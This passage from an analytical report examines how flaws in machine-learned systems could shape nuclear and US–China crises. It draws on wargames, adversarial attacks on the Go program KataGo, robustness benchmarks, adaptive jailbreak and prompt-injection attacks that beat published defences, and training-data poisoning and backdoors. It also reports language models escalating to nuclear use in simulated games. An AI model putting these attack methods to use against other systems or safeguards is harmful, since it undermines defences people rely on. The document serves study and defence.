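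Teams also tried to make their weakness matter less, sometimes in dangerous ways. Many *predelegated* nuclear use, giving lower commanders authority to launch without a further order. Others turned to automatic launch, in one case by stressing "dead hand" orders, under which weapons would launch even if the leaders were dead or cut off. In the first scenario, which was well short of full-scale war, one team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State about this order.

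That plan makes sense because if cutting off the leaders no longer prevents retaliation, A gains little from its exploit and has less reason to strike. But the team had also made a computer intrusion sufficient cause for nuclear war. An officer who lost contact with headquarters because of a fault, or an attack meant only for conventional forces, would have to decide whether the condition for launch had been met. A weakness could therefore make an accidental launch more likely even if it made the cabinet itself more cautious.

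### How much weight the results can bear

With about 28 teams in each condition, 21 per cent is roughly six teams and 11 per cent is three, too few to say that having a weakness as well as an exploit made nuclear use less likely. The evidence for a difference between teams with and without an exploit is much stronger. All nine teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit, which would happen only about once in 500 tries if each had been as likely to lack one as to have one. The alert figures from the first scenario are weaker evidence, because the gap between teams with and without an exploit is about seven teams out of 115, which could easily be chance.

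Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit unusually powerful. A single attack could shut down a nuclear arsenal only if the target ran everything through a very centralised system with few backups. They expected cyber operations to have little effect on behaviour, as earlier research had found, so they chose a worst case in which a lack of effect would be convincing. This strengthens the finding about fear, since even a vulnerability that might let a rival disable the whole arsenal didn't lead teams without an exploit of their own to strike first. But it makes the finding about confidence harder to generalise, because real exploits would rarely be this powerful.

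It is also debatable whether the teams with an exploit were overconfident, since they had read that it had a high probability of success. Better evidence of overconfidence comes from the teams that invented an exploit, and from those that planned to patch their own weakness after reading that nobody knew how. Both groups made assumptions about computers that their briefing did not support.

Each team submitted one plan per scenario, and nobody played Other State to respond to it, so the game can't show what Other State would have done on finding that its command links had stopped working. It therefore tests only half of Gartzke and Lindsay's most dangerous case, in which A grows bolder because of a secret and B, unaware of the secret, refuses to back down. The players did grow bolder, but whether B would have refused to back down is still a matter of theory.

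About 71 per cent of the players were American, and their experience ranged from student to former head of state. Only 15 per cent called themselves cyber experts and 16 per cent nuclear experts. This mix makes the results less likely to reflect the habits of one profession, but a real cabinet would have specialists to question what the exploit could do. Players also had far less to lose than a real cabinet, which might have made them reckless, though most were plainly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. One player acting as head of state who pushed to use them reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team.

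Two features of the game limit what it can show about a perishable exploit. Other State had already seized territory in the first scenario and invaded in the second, so no team had to decide whether to start a war. The game therefore shows how an exploit may widen a conflict that someone else has begun. Also, every team with an exploit read the same warning that its access might not last, so we can't tell how much of the aggression came from fear of losing the exploit rather than from simply having it.

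In the first scenario, more than half of the teams that had only an exploit didn't use it, despite the warning that it might expire, and many teams said they were keeping it in reserve. Most used it when the stakes rose. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, waiting for higher stakes is also the best policy for an exploit that is fairly likely to last. This suggests that a vague warning of expiry didn't make most teams rush, though a known date might have. A direct test would put two groups in a crisis where nobody has fired yet and give them the same exploit, but tell one that the access should last for years and the other that it will close in six weeks.

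The exploit also worked against nuclear command, control and communications systems, with no AI involved. A's netting would hide some launchers from B's model, but B could still fire all its weapons. Such a small advantage might embolden A much less than the ability to disable an arsenal.

### Why a few hubs invite attack

If an attacker's confidence is the danger, it matters when that confidence is reasonable. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that this depends more on the shape of the target's network than on any single flaw. A network consists of linked nodes, and a hub is a node with many links. The internet can lose many nodes at random and keep working because it has so many small nodes and alternative routes. A network that sends everything through a few hubs can collapse when it loses one or two of them. Governments often choose to centralise nuclear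 command in this way because they want very few people to be able to order a launch.

Schneider uses this, together with whether a state's nuclear and conventional forces share sensors and communications, to predict which route to nuclear use is most likely.

| | A few large hubs with few routes | Many small nodes with many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems separate | Deliberate use, as part of a strategy | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |
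| Nuclear and conventional systems shared | Inadvertent use, as an unintended result of conventional fighting | Accidental use, which nobody chose |

Separate systems with a few hubs are attractive targets for deliberate attack because the attacker knows exactly what it is hitting and can expect the damage to spread. Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of disabling any one hub. If B has a single hub, A has the same chance of blinding B. If B has four, each able to do the whole job and each needing its own exploit, A's chance of disabling all of them falls to about 41 per cent, and few governments would risk nuclear war on those odds.

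Some attacks on hubs would themselves create a deadline for A to strike. If A cut the power or cooling to a data centre, for example, B's generators and manual backups would keep the outage short, so A would have to strike almost at once to benefit. Schneider thinks this could increase the pressure for deliberate nuclear use. As with Israel's pagers, deciding to use the exploit would be nearly the same as deciding to widen the war.

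AI has changed where the hubs are. During the Cold War, warning of a missile launch depended on a few satellites. Countries like the United States now have many more sensors of different kinds, and use machine learning to help combine the data at a few processing centres. Losing a satellite therefore does less harm than it used to, while corrupting a processing centre could do more.

Schneider considers attacks on trust in data the most dangerous because they are more likely to succeed than an attack that knocks out a command post. In the Texas National Security Review podcast episode *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, she recalls serving in South Korea as a young lieutenant in the early 2000s. She watched a screen, ready to call a general if the North attacked. When a track appeared to be coming south, a more experienced colleague explained that a sensor tended to malfunction at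 that time of day. She could dismiss that track and still trust the rest of the data. She thinks that with today's mass of sensors and algorithms, she would have to believe all of the data or none of it.

An operator in that position might panic, and if forces were on alert and commanders already had authority to launch, the panic could lead to an accidental launch. No case or experiment supports the step from panic to launch, and it doesn't fit well with the wargame, in which doubt slowed people down. Schneider herself notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms.

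False data can also make an operator more confident if the tampering goes unnoticed. In the podcast, Schneider suggests that today's AI tools encourage users' trust, so a successful deception could create misplaced certainty. This version of the danger is closer to what the wargame found. It could affect either side, since A could be just as wrong to trust an AI model's prediction that an exploit would succeed.

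For protection, Schneider recommends redundant hubs for sensing and command, the safest and most expensive option. Hardening the existing hubs costs less, but a government can't prove that its defenders will keep every attacker out. If it wants to keep launch authority in a few hands, it can at least add different routes to those command posts, such as satellite links alongside radio relays. It also needs manual ways to operate the system and staff who know its weaknesses.

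Such measures reduce A's confidence without giving a computer or a junior officer the power to launch, so they are better remedies than the ones many players chose. One side effect is that an attack that needs four exploits at once, as Stuxnet did, is more perishable than an attack that needs one. A state that assembled such an attack would have less time to use it, but also less reason to think it would work.

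### Wargames about unreliable AI

Several later games have dealt with AI directly. The game in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a controlled test of reliability. In it, 107 national security experts in 21 teams advised an American president during a standoff between a carrier group and Chinese maritime militia boats near Taiwan. They set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, which some teams believed to be highly accurate and others much less so. In the next move, every team learned that the weapon had killed militia members.

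The weapon's stated accuracy had no statistically significant effect on the experts' choices, although there was a tendency towards one. With about five teams for each combination of accuracy and crew training, the game could have detected only a large effect. The game was also about the reliability of the players' own AI, and no player had the chance to exploit a rival's.

*Algorithmic Stability* describes two games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, ran in 2023. The 29 players, all national security professionals, faced a nuclear rival that grew steadily more aggressive. Only half of the design gave players an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its forces. Having the estimate didn't significantly change their strategy early in the crisis, their choice of targets or their assessment of the nuclear risk. But after the rival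 launched large conventional strikes, players without the estimate chose a significantly stronger conventional response.

Ignorance made these players more aggressive, while uncertainty made players more careful in the game by Schneider and colleagues. Both results may hold, because the players were uncertain about different things. A state that doubts its own weapons has reason to avoid a fight, but one that can't judge its rival's weapons may hit harder to be safe, particularly once fighting has started. Still, CSIS made at least six comparisons with 29 people. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, six independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time.

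The players' discussions bear more directly on the netting. Those who knew about the rival's AI talked about spoofing the programs that advised its leaders, hoping to slow the crisis and gain some leverage. They were warier of attacking the data centres that ran those programs, because data centres often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. Some players who lacked the information worried that cutting the rival's communications would deprive its algorithms of new data and make bad advice worse. If A cut off the data to B's model to gain time, B might then act on outdated information.

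An exercise by Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, came closer to B's position. Policy and technical experts advised a fictional government as it added AI to its nuclear command, and one round included attacks on the AI that supported its decisions. Data poisoning was a major fear, especially when leaders depended on a single system that merged many sources. The players trusted human advice more than the AI's. Some suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted, without knowing whether that was technically possible. Some were willing to leave the AI running to test it, but not to act on its output.

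If real governments are as suspicious, B will rely less on its model and A will gain less from its netting. But suspicious leaders may also reject a system's output when it is correct, as Wehsener and colleagues point out. The exercise was a discussion without a comparison group, so it can suggest what worries such people but not how often the worry would change a decision.

More recent games have involved AI that malfunctions or misjudges. Between August 2023 and November 2024, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas ran the *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, in which people from government, the military, industry and universities decided how to use a new AI tool as tension over Taiwan rose. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a Chinese general in a Hoover Institution game in autumn 2025, in which an AI-enabled defensive system helped push a crisis to the brink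 of war. Keating is a journalist describing a single session, so the account can't show how often that happens.

Researchers can run such games much more cheaply with language models as players, but the results may be a poor guide to how cabinets would behave. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that the models in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. The scenarios differed, but only 9 per cent of the human teams used nuclear weapons in the harder half of the International Crisis Wargame. Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide data on language models, not on human behaviour. They suspect that the models escalate partly because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down.

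None of these games gave a team both a working exploit against a rival's AI and a date on which the exploit would expire. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) notes that the AI most relevant to nuclear decisions is classified and that some of it does not exist yet. The designers of such a game would therefore have to invent the exploit, as Schneider and colleagues did, and the players' confidence in it would again depend on how the designers described it.

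## Flaws in machine-learned systems: the Go program KataGo

A's netting relies on a mistake that B's model learned in training. None of the cases so far involved such a mistake, but the board game Go provides a long public record of attacks on a learned system and attempts to repair it. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers repeatedly beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, even as its developer and then the researchers themselves tried to fix it.

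Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks began. It learned by *self-play*, playing against itself and training on the results. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human professionals.

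### How a weak player beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but could not see its numerical weights. They also assumed KataGo would not change during the attack. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access, so A would need a working copy of B's model to do the same.

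The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary played at random at first and would have lost every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues began with early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won by luring KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

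Researchers repeated the attack against the repaired program and produced a different adversary, using about 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo's training took. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the group.

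This adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82 per cent of games at a million visits and 72 per cent at ten million. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of those two levels. Ten million visits takes more than an hour a move on a good home computer.

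The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats those same amateurs. Go players therefore can't always be ranked from weakest to strongest by who beats whom. Similarly, a general who knows only that B's model outperforms human analysts knows little about how it will do against someone trying to fool it.

The same adversary, with no further training, won 6.1 per cent of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against a third, ELF OpenGo. People who understood the idea did much better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other players used the ring to beat several more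 programs, and *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that amateurs can do it.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo heavily for about three years before this without looking for the flaw, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring was taking shape. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against an updated KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated program, using about half as much computing as the first ring attack had needed. The retrained adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits.

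Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had trained on many more such positions. They also tested two defences of their own. The first was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning trick and KataGo then trained against it, playing 18 per cent of its training games against the attacker. The second was to replace KataGo's neural network with one of a different type.

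Replacing the convolutional network tested a plausible explanation for the flaw. KataGo's convolutional network analysed the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so it might have had trouble detecting that a long chain of stones closes into a ring. A *vision transformer* can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with this design from scratch, and it reached roughly top human level.

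| Defence | New attack | Visits used by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" trick | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
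| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift trick, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule. When KataGo searches more deeply, the gift trick works less well than the rings do.

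None of the defences stopped a determined attacker, and nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The variations look alike to a human and are about equally easy to handle, but KataGo had to learn each one more or less separately.

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the newly trained attacker could beat KataGo at 512 visits but almost never at 4,096, where the original attack had won nearly every game. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any single fixed attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They borrowed Jervis's idea of a balance between offence and defence and concluded that it favours attackers, because an attacker can beat a finished defence with a fraction of the computing used to train the defended program. A defender who could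 find new attacks with much less computing might do better.

With the network type ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions it misjudges, because its opponent plays the same way. If that is right, an AI model that trains mainly in a simulator against copies of itself could have similar blind spots. B's launcher-finding model would have different ones, because it learns from labelled photographs.

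### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

The Go results are more than two years old. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two kinds of network in alternating layers. This cut the original ring attack's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent and made the program stronger at ordinary Go. But they measured the attack's success on 24 existing games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, and KataGo's history shows that a good score against an old attack is little evidence of resistance to a new one.

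Learned players in other games have similar flaws. *When Actions Disappear* (May 2026) describes attacks on self-play agents in small games, including simplified forms of poker. It reports that the agents did not recover with further training and that the attack also worked against other agents. Unlike the Go adversary, the attacker could take away some of a player's legal moves at important moments.

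Researchers have standard tests for image recognition, the field closest to B's model. An attacker may change every pixel of a photograph, but only slightly, and the score is the share of photographs that a model still labels correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained on such attacks to make them more robust. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model labelled 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28 per cent under attack. The best ordinary model scored 99.5 per cent on unaltered pictures.

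On ImageNet, a harder collection with many more categories, the 30 hardened models averaged 73 per cent accuracy normally and 47 per cent under attack, although the attacker could change the pixels only half as much. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports figures from November 2026 for eleven of the hardened models it tests, which score between about 70 and 79 per cent normally and between 39 and 54 per cent under attack.

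Bunzel compared each hardened ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same design and found the hardened model 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. B might reasonably choose not to harden its model if it expected to meet many launchers and few disguised ones. These tests also overstate the defender's robustness in one respect, because A's netting can change the picture of a launcher as much as A likes.

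Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read while working for somebody else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed a new attack for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

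The gap came from how the earlier tests worked. Two of the defences, for instance, try to keep a model focused on its user's request, and standard attacks beat them as little as 1 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues used a program that proposed attacks, scored them against the defended model and improved the best ones, and these attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. They also held a contest in which more than 500 participants found 265 working attacks on one of the two defences and 178 on the other.

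Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten at all, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and as many tries as needed. A wartime enemy would usually get far fewer tries at the real system. Their results therefore apply better to an attacker who has captured or copied B's model than to one who has only seen it from outside.

Training can still reduce the danger. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking and a defending language model against each other, much as in the nine rounds of Go. This cut the success rates of three established attacks from 45, 49 and 62 per cent against the original model to 7, 10 and 25 per cent. Those attacks adapt to the model's answers, but nobody had designed them for this defence.

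The most promising defences limit what a fooled model can do. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests AI agents that use tools such as email, and finds that each time defenders improve a filter for malicious text, an attacker can search again for text that gets past it. The two defences that held up best restrict where a tool's inputs may come from. For example, an agent might accept a bank account number from its user but never from an email, so a hidden instruction to pay someone else would fail even if the model followed it.

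### Painted tanks and poisoned photographs

An enemy might use such a flaw against a military sensor. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022) describes a hypothetical American model that identifies enemy tanks. If it learned from pictures of tanks in desert colours, the enemy could repaint them in woodland colours, and a scouting drone might then overlook them, even though a human would still recognise them as tanks. In a well-known laboratory demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a panda in ways people couldn't see, and an AI model confidently classified it as a gibbon.

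The enemy could also poison the model's training data years earlier. Starck and colleagues imagine the enemy painting a red star on every vehicle it expects American satellites to photograph, so that the model learns that enemy tanks have red stars. When war comes, the enemy paints over the stars, and it could even put stars on civilian vehicles to draw fire. Analysts would struggle to catch this because there are too many training images to check each one. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies similarly invented an army under General Patton to mislead German analysts about where to put their defences.

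Both tank examples are invented, so they don't show how often such a trick would work in the field. But B still has reason to worry about poisoning. Nasr and colleagues note that published defences against poisoned data and backdoors keep failing when other researchers attack them, as do defences against doctored images.

### How learned flaws differ from software bugs

A programmer can usually repair a bug by correcting the faulty lines of code, but KataGo's mistake about rings has no such lines behind it. Wang and colleagues found a few channels in one layer of its network that seem linked to the mistake, but an engineer cannot rewrite them like lines of code. The developer could only add more training examples, which protected KataGo against rings like those it had seen.

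Engineers can sometimes repair the system around a model rather than the model itself. The rule about passing ended the first Go attack, and limits on an agent's tools work similarly. B could send any image of a suspicious empty field to a human analyst, or compare it with radar. Either check would make the netting less effective, and B would not have to find out why its model makes the mistake. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a warning that armed forces could face an "interminable battle" to protect their own AI and attack their rivals'. The Go record supports that warning for models, but less so for the systems that contain them.

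Retraining can disable an attack by accident, as code revision did to some of BUSBY's exploits. When Wang and colleagues tested their ring attack on older versions of KataGo, it worked on one from about a quarter of the way through the program's training but not on a much earlier one. However, the general weakness to rings persisted through 17 months of training aimed at it, from December 2022 to May 2024, and also appeared in a program with a different kind of network.

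A's engineers may therefore be wrong to expect that the netting will stop working against B's new model. If B doesn't know about the trick and trains the new model on much the same photographs, the flaw may well survive. If B has learned of it, this pattern of netting will probably stop working, but a different one might work. A's deadline is real only if replacing the model removes the flaw, and A may have no way to find out before B replaces it.

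A software exploit normally works only on the program it was written for, but the ring attack occasionally worked on programs that the adversary had never played. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could practise on an open system and use the result on a closed one. A success rate of 3.5 or 6.1 per cent would be useless for the opening move of a war. The human players' results were far better, which suggests that A would gain more from understanding why a model fails than from copying a trick that worked on another model.

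A also can't be as sure in advance that an attack will work as it could be with a software bug. An exploit for a bug may be unreliable too, but its owner can test it on the same version of the software and expect similar results on the target. The success rates of the Go attacks depended heavily on a setting the attacker didn't control. One fell from 81 per cent to 4 per cent when KataGo searched eight times as many positions. For B's model, the equivalents would be the light, the camera angle and the season. Starck and colleagues suggest that an enemy without a copy could learn how a targeting model behaves by sending out different vehicles to see which ones drew a response. They acknowledge that this would take time and that the enemy might lose the vehicles. B might also notice the pattern.

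A software exploit may stay hidden after it is used, as BUSBY's apparently did, but a Go game leaves a complete record of the attack. Netting leaves an image on B's server, which B will examine after missiles come out of a field its model classified as empty. B then knows about only one example of a weakness that may take many forms. A backdoor is easier to fix because it depends on one hidden trigger. Once B's engineers notice that the missed vehicles all had a small yellow square on the roof, they can filter out the square or go back to a clean model.

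### Three flaws and the timing formula

Some of these differences make the best moment for an attack earlier and others make it later. The size of each effect can be calculated with the formula from Axelrod and Iliev. Suppose the stakes each year are again the roll of a fair die and the discount factor is 0.9. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Flaw | *P* | *S* | Use it on a roll of | Value |
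|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn flaw that survives use | 0.95 | 0.8 | 2 or more | 12.94 |
| Backdoor that the target removes once seen | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4 or more | 4.55 |
| The same backdoor in a model soon to be replaced | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1 or more | 3.66 |

The stubborn flaw resembles KataGo's weakness to rings of stones, if the attacker can keep adapting the attack. Using it does little to reduce its future usefulness, so the attacker should use it on all but the most trivial occasions. The backdoor will almost certainly disappear after one use, so it is worth saving for something important.

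In the last row, the backdoor is as easy to remove as before, but its chance of lasting unused has changed, which lowers the threshold from 4 to 1. An owner who used the backdoor every year would get 3.66 in either case, because they would never rely on it surviving a year of waiting. Waiting for a 4 raises the value to 4.55 if the model is going to stay in service, but lowers it to 2.97 if the target will probably replace the model. The rush is therefore due to the expected replacement, since the risk of losing a flaw by using it is, by itself, a reason to wait.

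So A's best threshold depends heavily on what it expects the new model to do. With *S* at 0.05, the best threshold is 1 when *P* is below about 0.35, 2 up to about 0.63, 3 up to about 0.85, and 4 above that. If A thinks its trick has an even chance of fooling the new model, it already has reason to pass up the smallest occasions.

Now suppose A isn't sure that the attack will work at all. Let *q* be the chance that it does, and suppose that a failure gains nothing and loses nothing, apart from exposing the trick as much as a success would. Every expected gain shrinks by the factor *q*, and so the value of the exploit shrinks from *V* to *qV*. The owner should use it when

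*qs* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*qV*

and *q* cancels from both sides. An exploit with an even chance of working is worth half as much as a certain one, but its owner should use it on exactly the same occasions. The result is the same if the doubt is about whether the flaw exists in the first place, because a dud gains nothing whenever A tries it.

Failure may of course be expensive. A launcher that moves into the open under netting that doesn't work is an easy target. If a failed attempt loses *f*, and *V*′ is what the exploit is worth once that risk counts, the condition becomes

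*qs* − (1 − *q*)*f* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*′

and the doubt no longer cancels. Take the backdoor in the model that B will soon replace, give it an even chance of working, and let a failure lose 3. An attempt then gains *s*/2 − 1.5 on average, which is negative on a roll of 1 or 2 and zero on a 3. The best threshold rises from 1 to 4, and the value of the exploit falls from 3.66 to 0.59. Under the same assumptions the threshold rises from 2 to 4 for the stubborn flaw and from 4 to 5 for the backdoor in a model that stays in service.

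But when a launcher must cross open ground anyway, A loses nothing by trying the netting, so doubt about whether it will fool B's model gives A no reason to hold back.

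## Fragile military AI in a crisis between the United States and China

The United States and China could each have a flaw in their military AI and a way to exploit the other's, unlike in the strait scenario, where A has the exploit and B has the flaw. Their armed forces are adopting AI to find targets and advise commanders, and people in both countries are working on ways to make the other side's AI fail. Analysts disagree about whether such flaws would hurry the two countries into a war or make them more careful, and no crisis has yet tested either view.

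### Depending on what an enemy can break

Schneider described the underlying danger several years before the wargame on nuclear command. Her *capability/vulnerability paradox* is that the digital systems that make a force stronger also make it easier to cripple. Her *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (CNAS, 2016) gives the example of the SA-3, an old anti-aircraft missile. Digital upgrades raise its advertised chance of destroying a target from 50 per cent to between 72 and 99 per cent. But the upgraded radar takes data from a network, which an enemy could use to get into the system. Its operators also need so little training that they may not notice when the screen is wrong.

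Such a force gives both sides a reason to strike first. The weaker state expects to lose if the stronger state's networks keep working, so it has reason to attack them at the start. The stronger state knows this and may want to destroy the weaker state's means of attack while its own networks still work.

Schneider compares digital networks with oil. The combustion engine gave armed forces tanks and aircraft but made them dependent on fuel that a rival might cut off. In 1941 an American oil embargo threatened to immobilise Japan's navy, which weighed heavily in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. Japan's position was closer to B's than to A's, because it feared losing its own strength. The comparison is weaker for AI because Japan could measure its oil reserves and estimate when they would run out, whereas a state seldom knows whether a rival can fool its AI.

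The danger arises only if B depends on the model and A knows how to fool it. If B's radar and spotters can find A's launchers without the model, A gains little by fooling it. Schneider thought in 2016 that few states, if any, depended completely on digital systems, though the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving that way. She considered a force most stable when digital systems improved it but it could still fight without them. A radar station, for example, might receive targets from headquarters but still be able to find its own.

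Schneider and Macdonald (2021), in *The Information Technology Counter-Revolution*, apply the paradox to a war over Taiwan. The island is close to China, while the United States would have to bring much of its force and supplies from far away. A quick war therefore favours China, which has a reason to hit American data hubs and satellites at the outset. The United States has a reason to use its networks to strike first, while they are still intact. Schneider and Macdonald think American forces depend on networks enough to be vulnerable but not enough to get the full benefit.

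Clarke and Whittlestone applied the idea to AI in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022). They suggest that AI will give attackers more targets, so that hitting a few data centres might do great damage, and that powerful but vulnerable military AI could create a "use-them-or-lose-them" dynamic. They spend only a few sentences on this, as one possibility among many, and don't argue for it.

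If A bombed B's data centre, B would know at once and might use its remaining weapons before it lost those too. If A instead used netting to fool B's model, B would see an empty field and have no reason to panic unless it suspected a trick.

### How fragile AI could hasten a war

Two studies from CSET examine in more detail how flaws in AI might lead to escalation. Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, covers cyber defences that learn from data what malicious software or normal network traffic looks like. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that one such defence, an antivirus product from Cylance, had learned to associate certain strings of characters with harmless files. When they added those strings to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84 per cent of them as harmless. Cylance disputed that this was a universal bypass and said it had fixed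 the flaw soon after hearing of it.

The Skylight researchers could study a commercial product using public information. A state that wants to defeat a rival's military network usually lacks such information, so it has to break in to copy the model or its training data. It could also plant a backdoor while the rival is still building the system. In one experiment, tampering with 1 per cent of the training data made a model accept 97 per cent of the malicious files that carried a chosen mark. An attacker would have to plant the backdoor long before any war, perhaps without knowing whether it would ever need it.

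The defender also has reasons to break into its rival's computers. Training a model to resist one trick may leave it open to another, as happened with KataGo, and there are too many possible tricks to test them all. Even a detector that catches 99 per cent of attempts has a better than 99 per cent chance of missing at least one of 500. A defender that knew which trick its rival had prepared could train against it or block it by ordinary means, and the easiest way to find out is to look inside the rival's computers.

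So each side has reason to break into the other's networks early, even if only to defend itself. The victim can't easily tell why the intruder came. If A steals B's training photographs, it might be doing routine spying, trying to improve its own model, or preparing for the netting. Hoffman expects such intrusions to increase mistrust in peacetime, since each one gives the victim a reason to intrude in return.

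In a crisis, a state without good intelligence on its rival's AI would hurry to get some, and would probably get caught more often. A state that found an intruder would have little time to decide whether an attack was coming, even if the intrusion dated from months earlier. A state that had tailored an attack to a particular defence would worry that the defence might change. Hoffman calls this a "use it or lose it" dilemma, and it is the one A faces in the strait. He adds that a state that suddenly discovered a flaw in its own defences might also consider pre-empting an attack.

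Hoffman presents this as a possible worst case. It assumes that learned defences will become good enough for states to rely on, and that they will stay as easy to fool as they were in experiments. He also acknowledges that cyber operations have rarely provoked a forceful response. Borghard and Lonergan, whose work he cites, argue that cyberattacks take too long to prepare for a state to produce one on demand in retaliation. If fooling an unfamiliar AI also takes months, a state that begins the work during a crisis may not finish before it ends.

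CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (Hoffman and Kim, 2023) describes three ways that AI used to inform commanders and political leaders could lead to escalation.

- **Accidental:** an operation that uses AI, or interferes with a rival's AI, causes failures that nobody foresaw. A's false data might spread from B's launcher-finding model into a system that warns of missile attack.
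- **Inadvertent:** AI that is insecure, poorly trained or unsuited to its task gives leaders bad information, and they take a step that they don't expect to widen the conflict but that does.
- **Deliberate:** a state discovers that a rival has compromised its AI, doubts that its forces will work or survive, and chooses to escalate because war already seems near.

Deliberate tampering bears most directly on the question of striking early. Suppose talks over the strait are failing, and B's security staff find that somebody has altered several thousand of the photographs used to train the launcher-finding model. They don't know who did it. The model passes every test, but a model with a backdoor would probably pass them too. Checking the photographs and retraining the model would take two months, and B's generals think war may be two weeks away. They also wonder what else the intruder reached.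 If A has seen the reports that B's units send to the model, it may know where those units are.

B's leaders now have to guess how much of their force they can rely on. If they wait, they may enter the war at a moment A chooses, unable to see much of what is happening. If they attack now, they can use what still works before A expects it. They would be starting a war because they doubted they could fight one later, even though no machine had acted on its own and nobody had misread a screen.

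B would reach that point only if it found the tampering but couldn't judge the damage in time, had no good substitute for the model, and already expected a war. Even then, B might hold back because it doubted the model, as many players in the wargame on nuclear command did when they doubted their own systems. But B might have weapons that don't need the model, such as missiles aimed at fixed targets like airfields. The deliberate route is therefore most plausible when the compromised AI matters more for B's defence than for its attack.

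### How it could make both sides more careful

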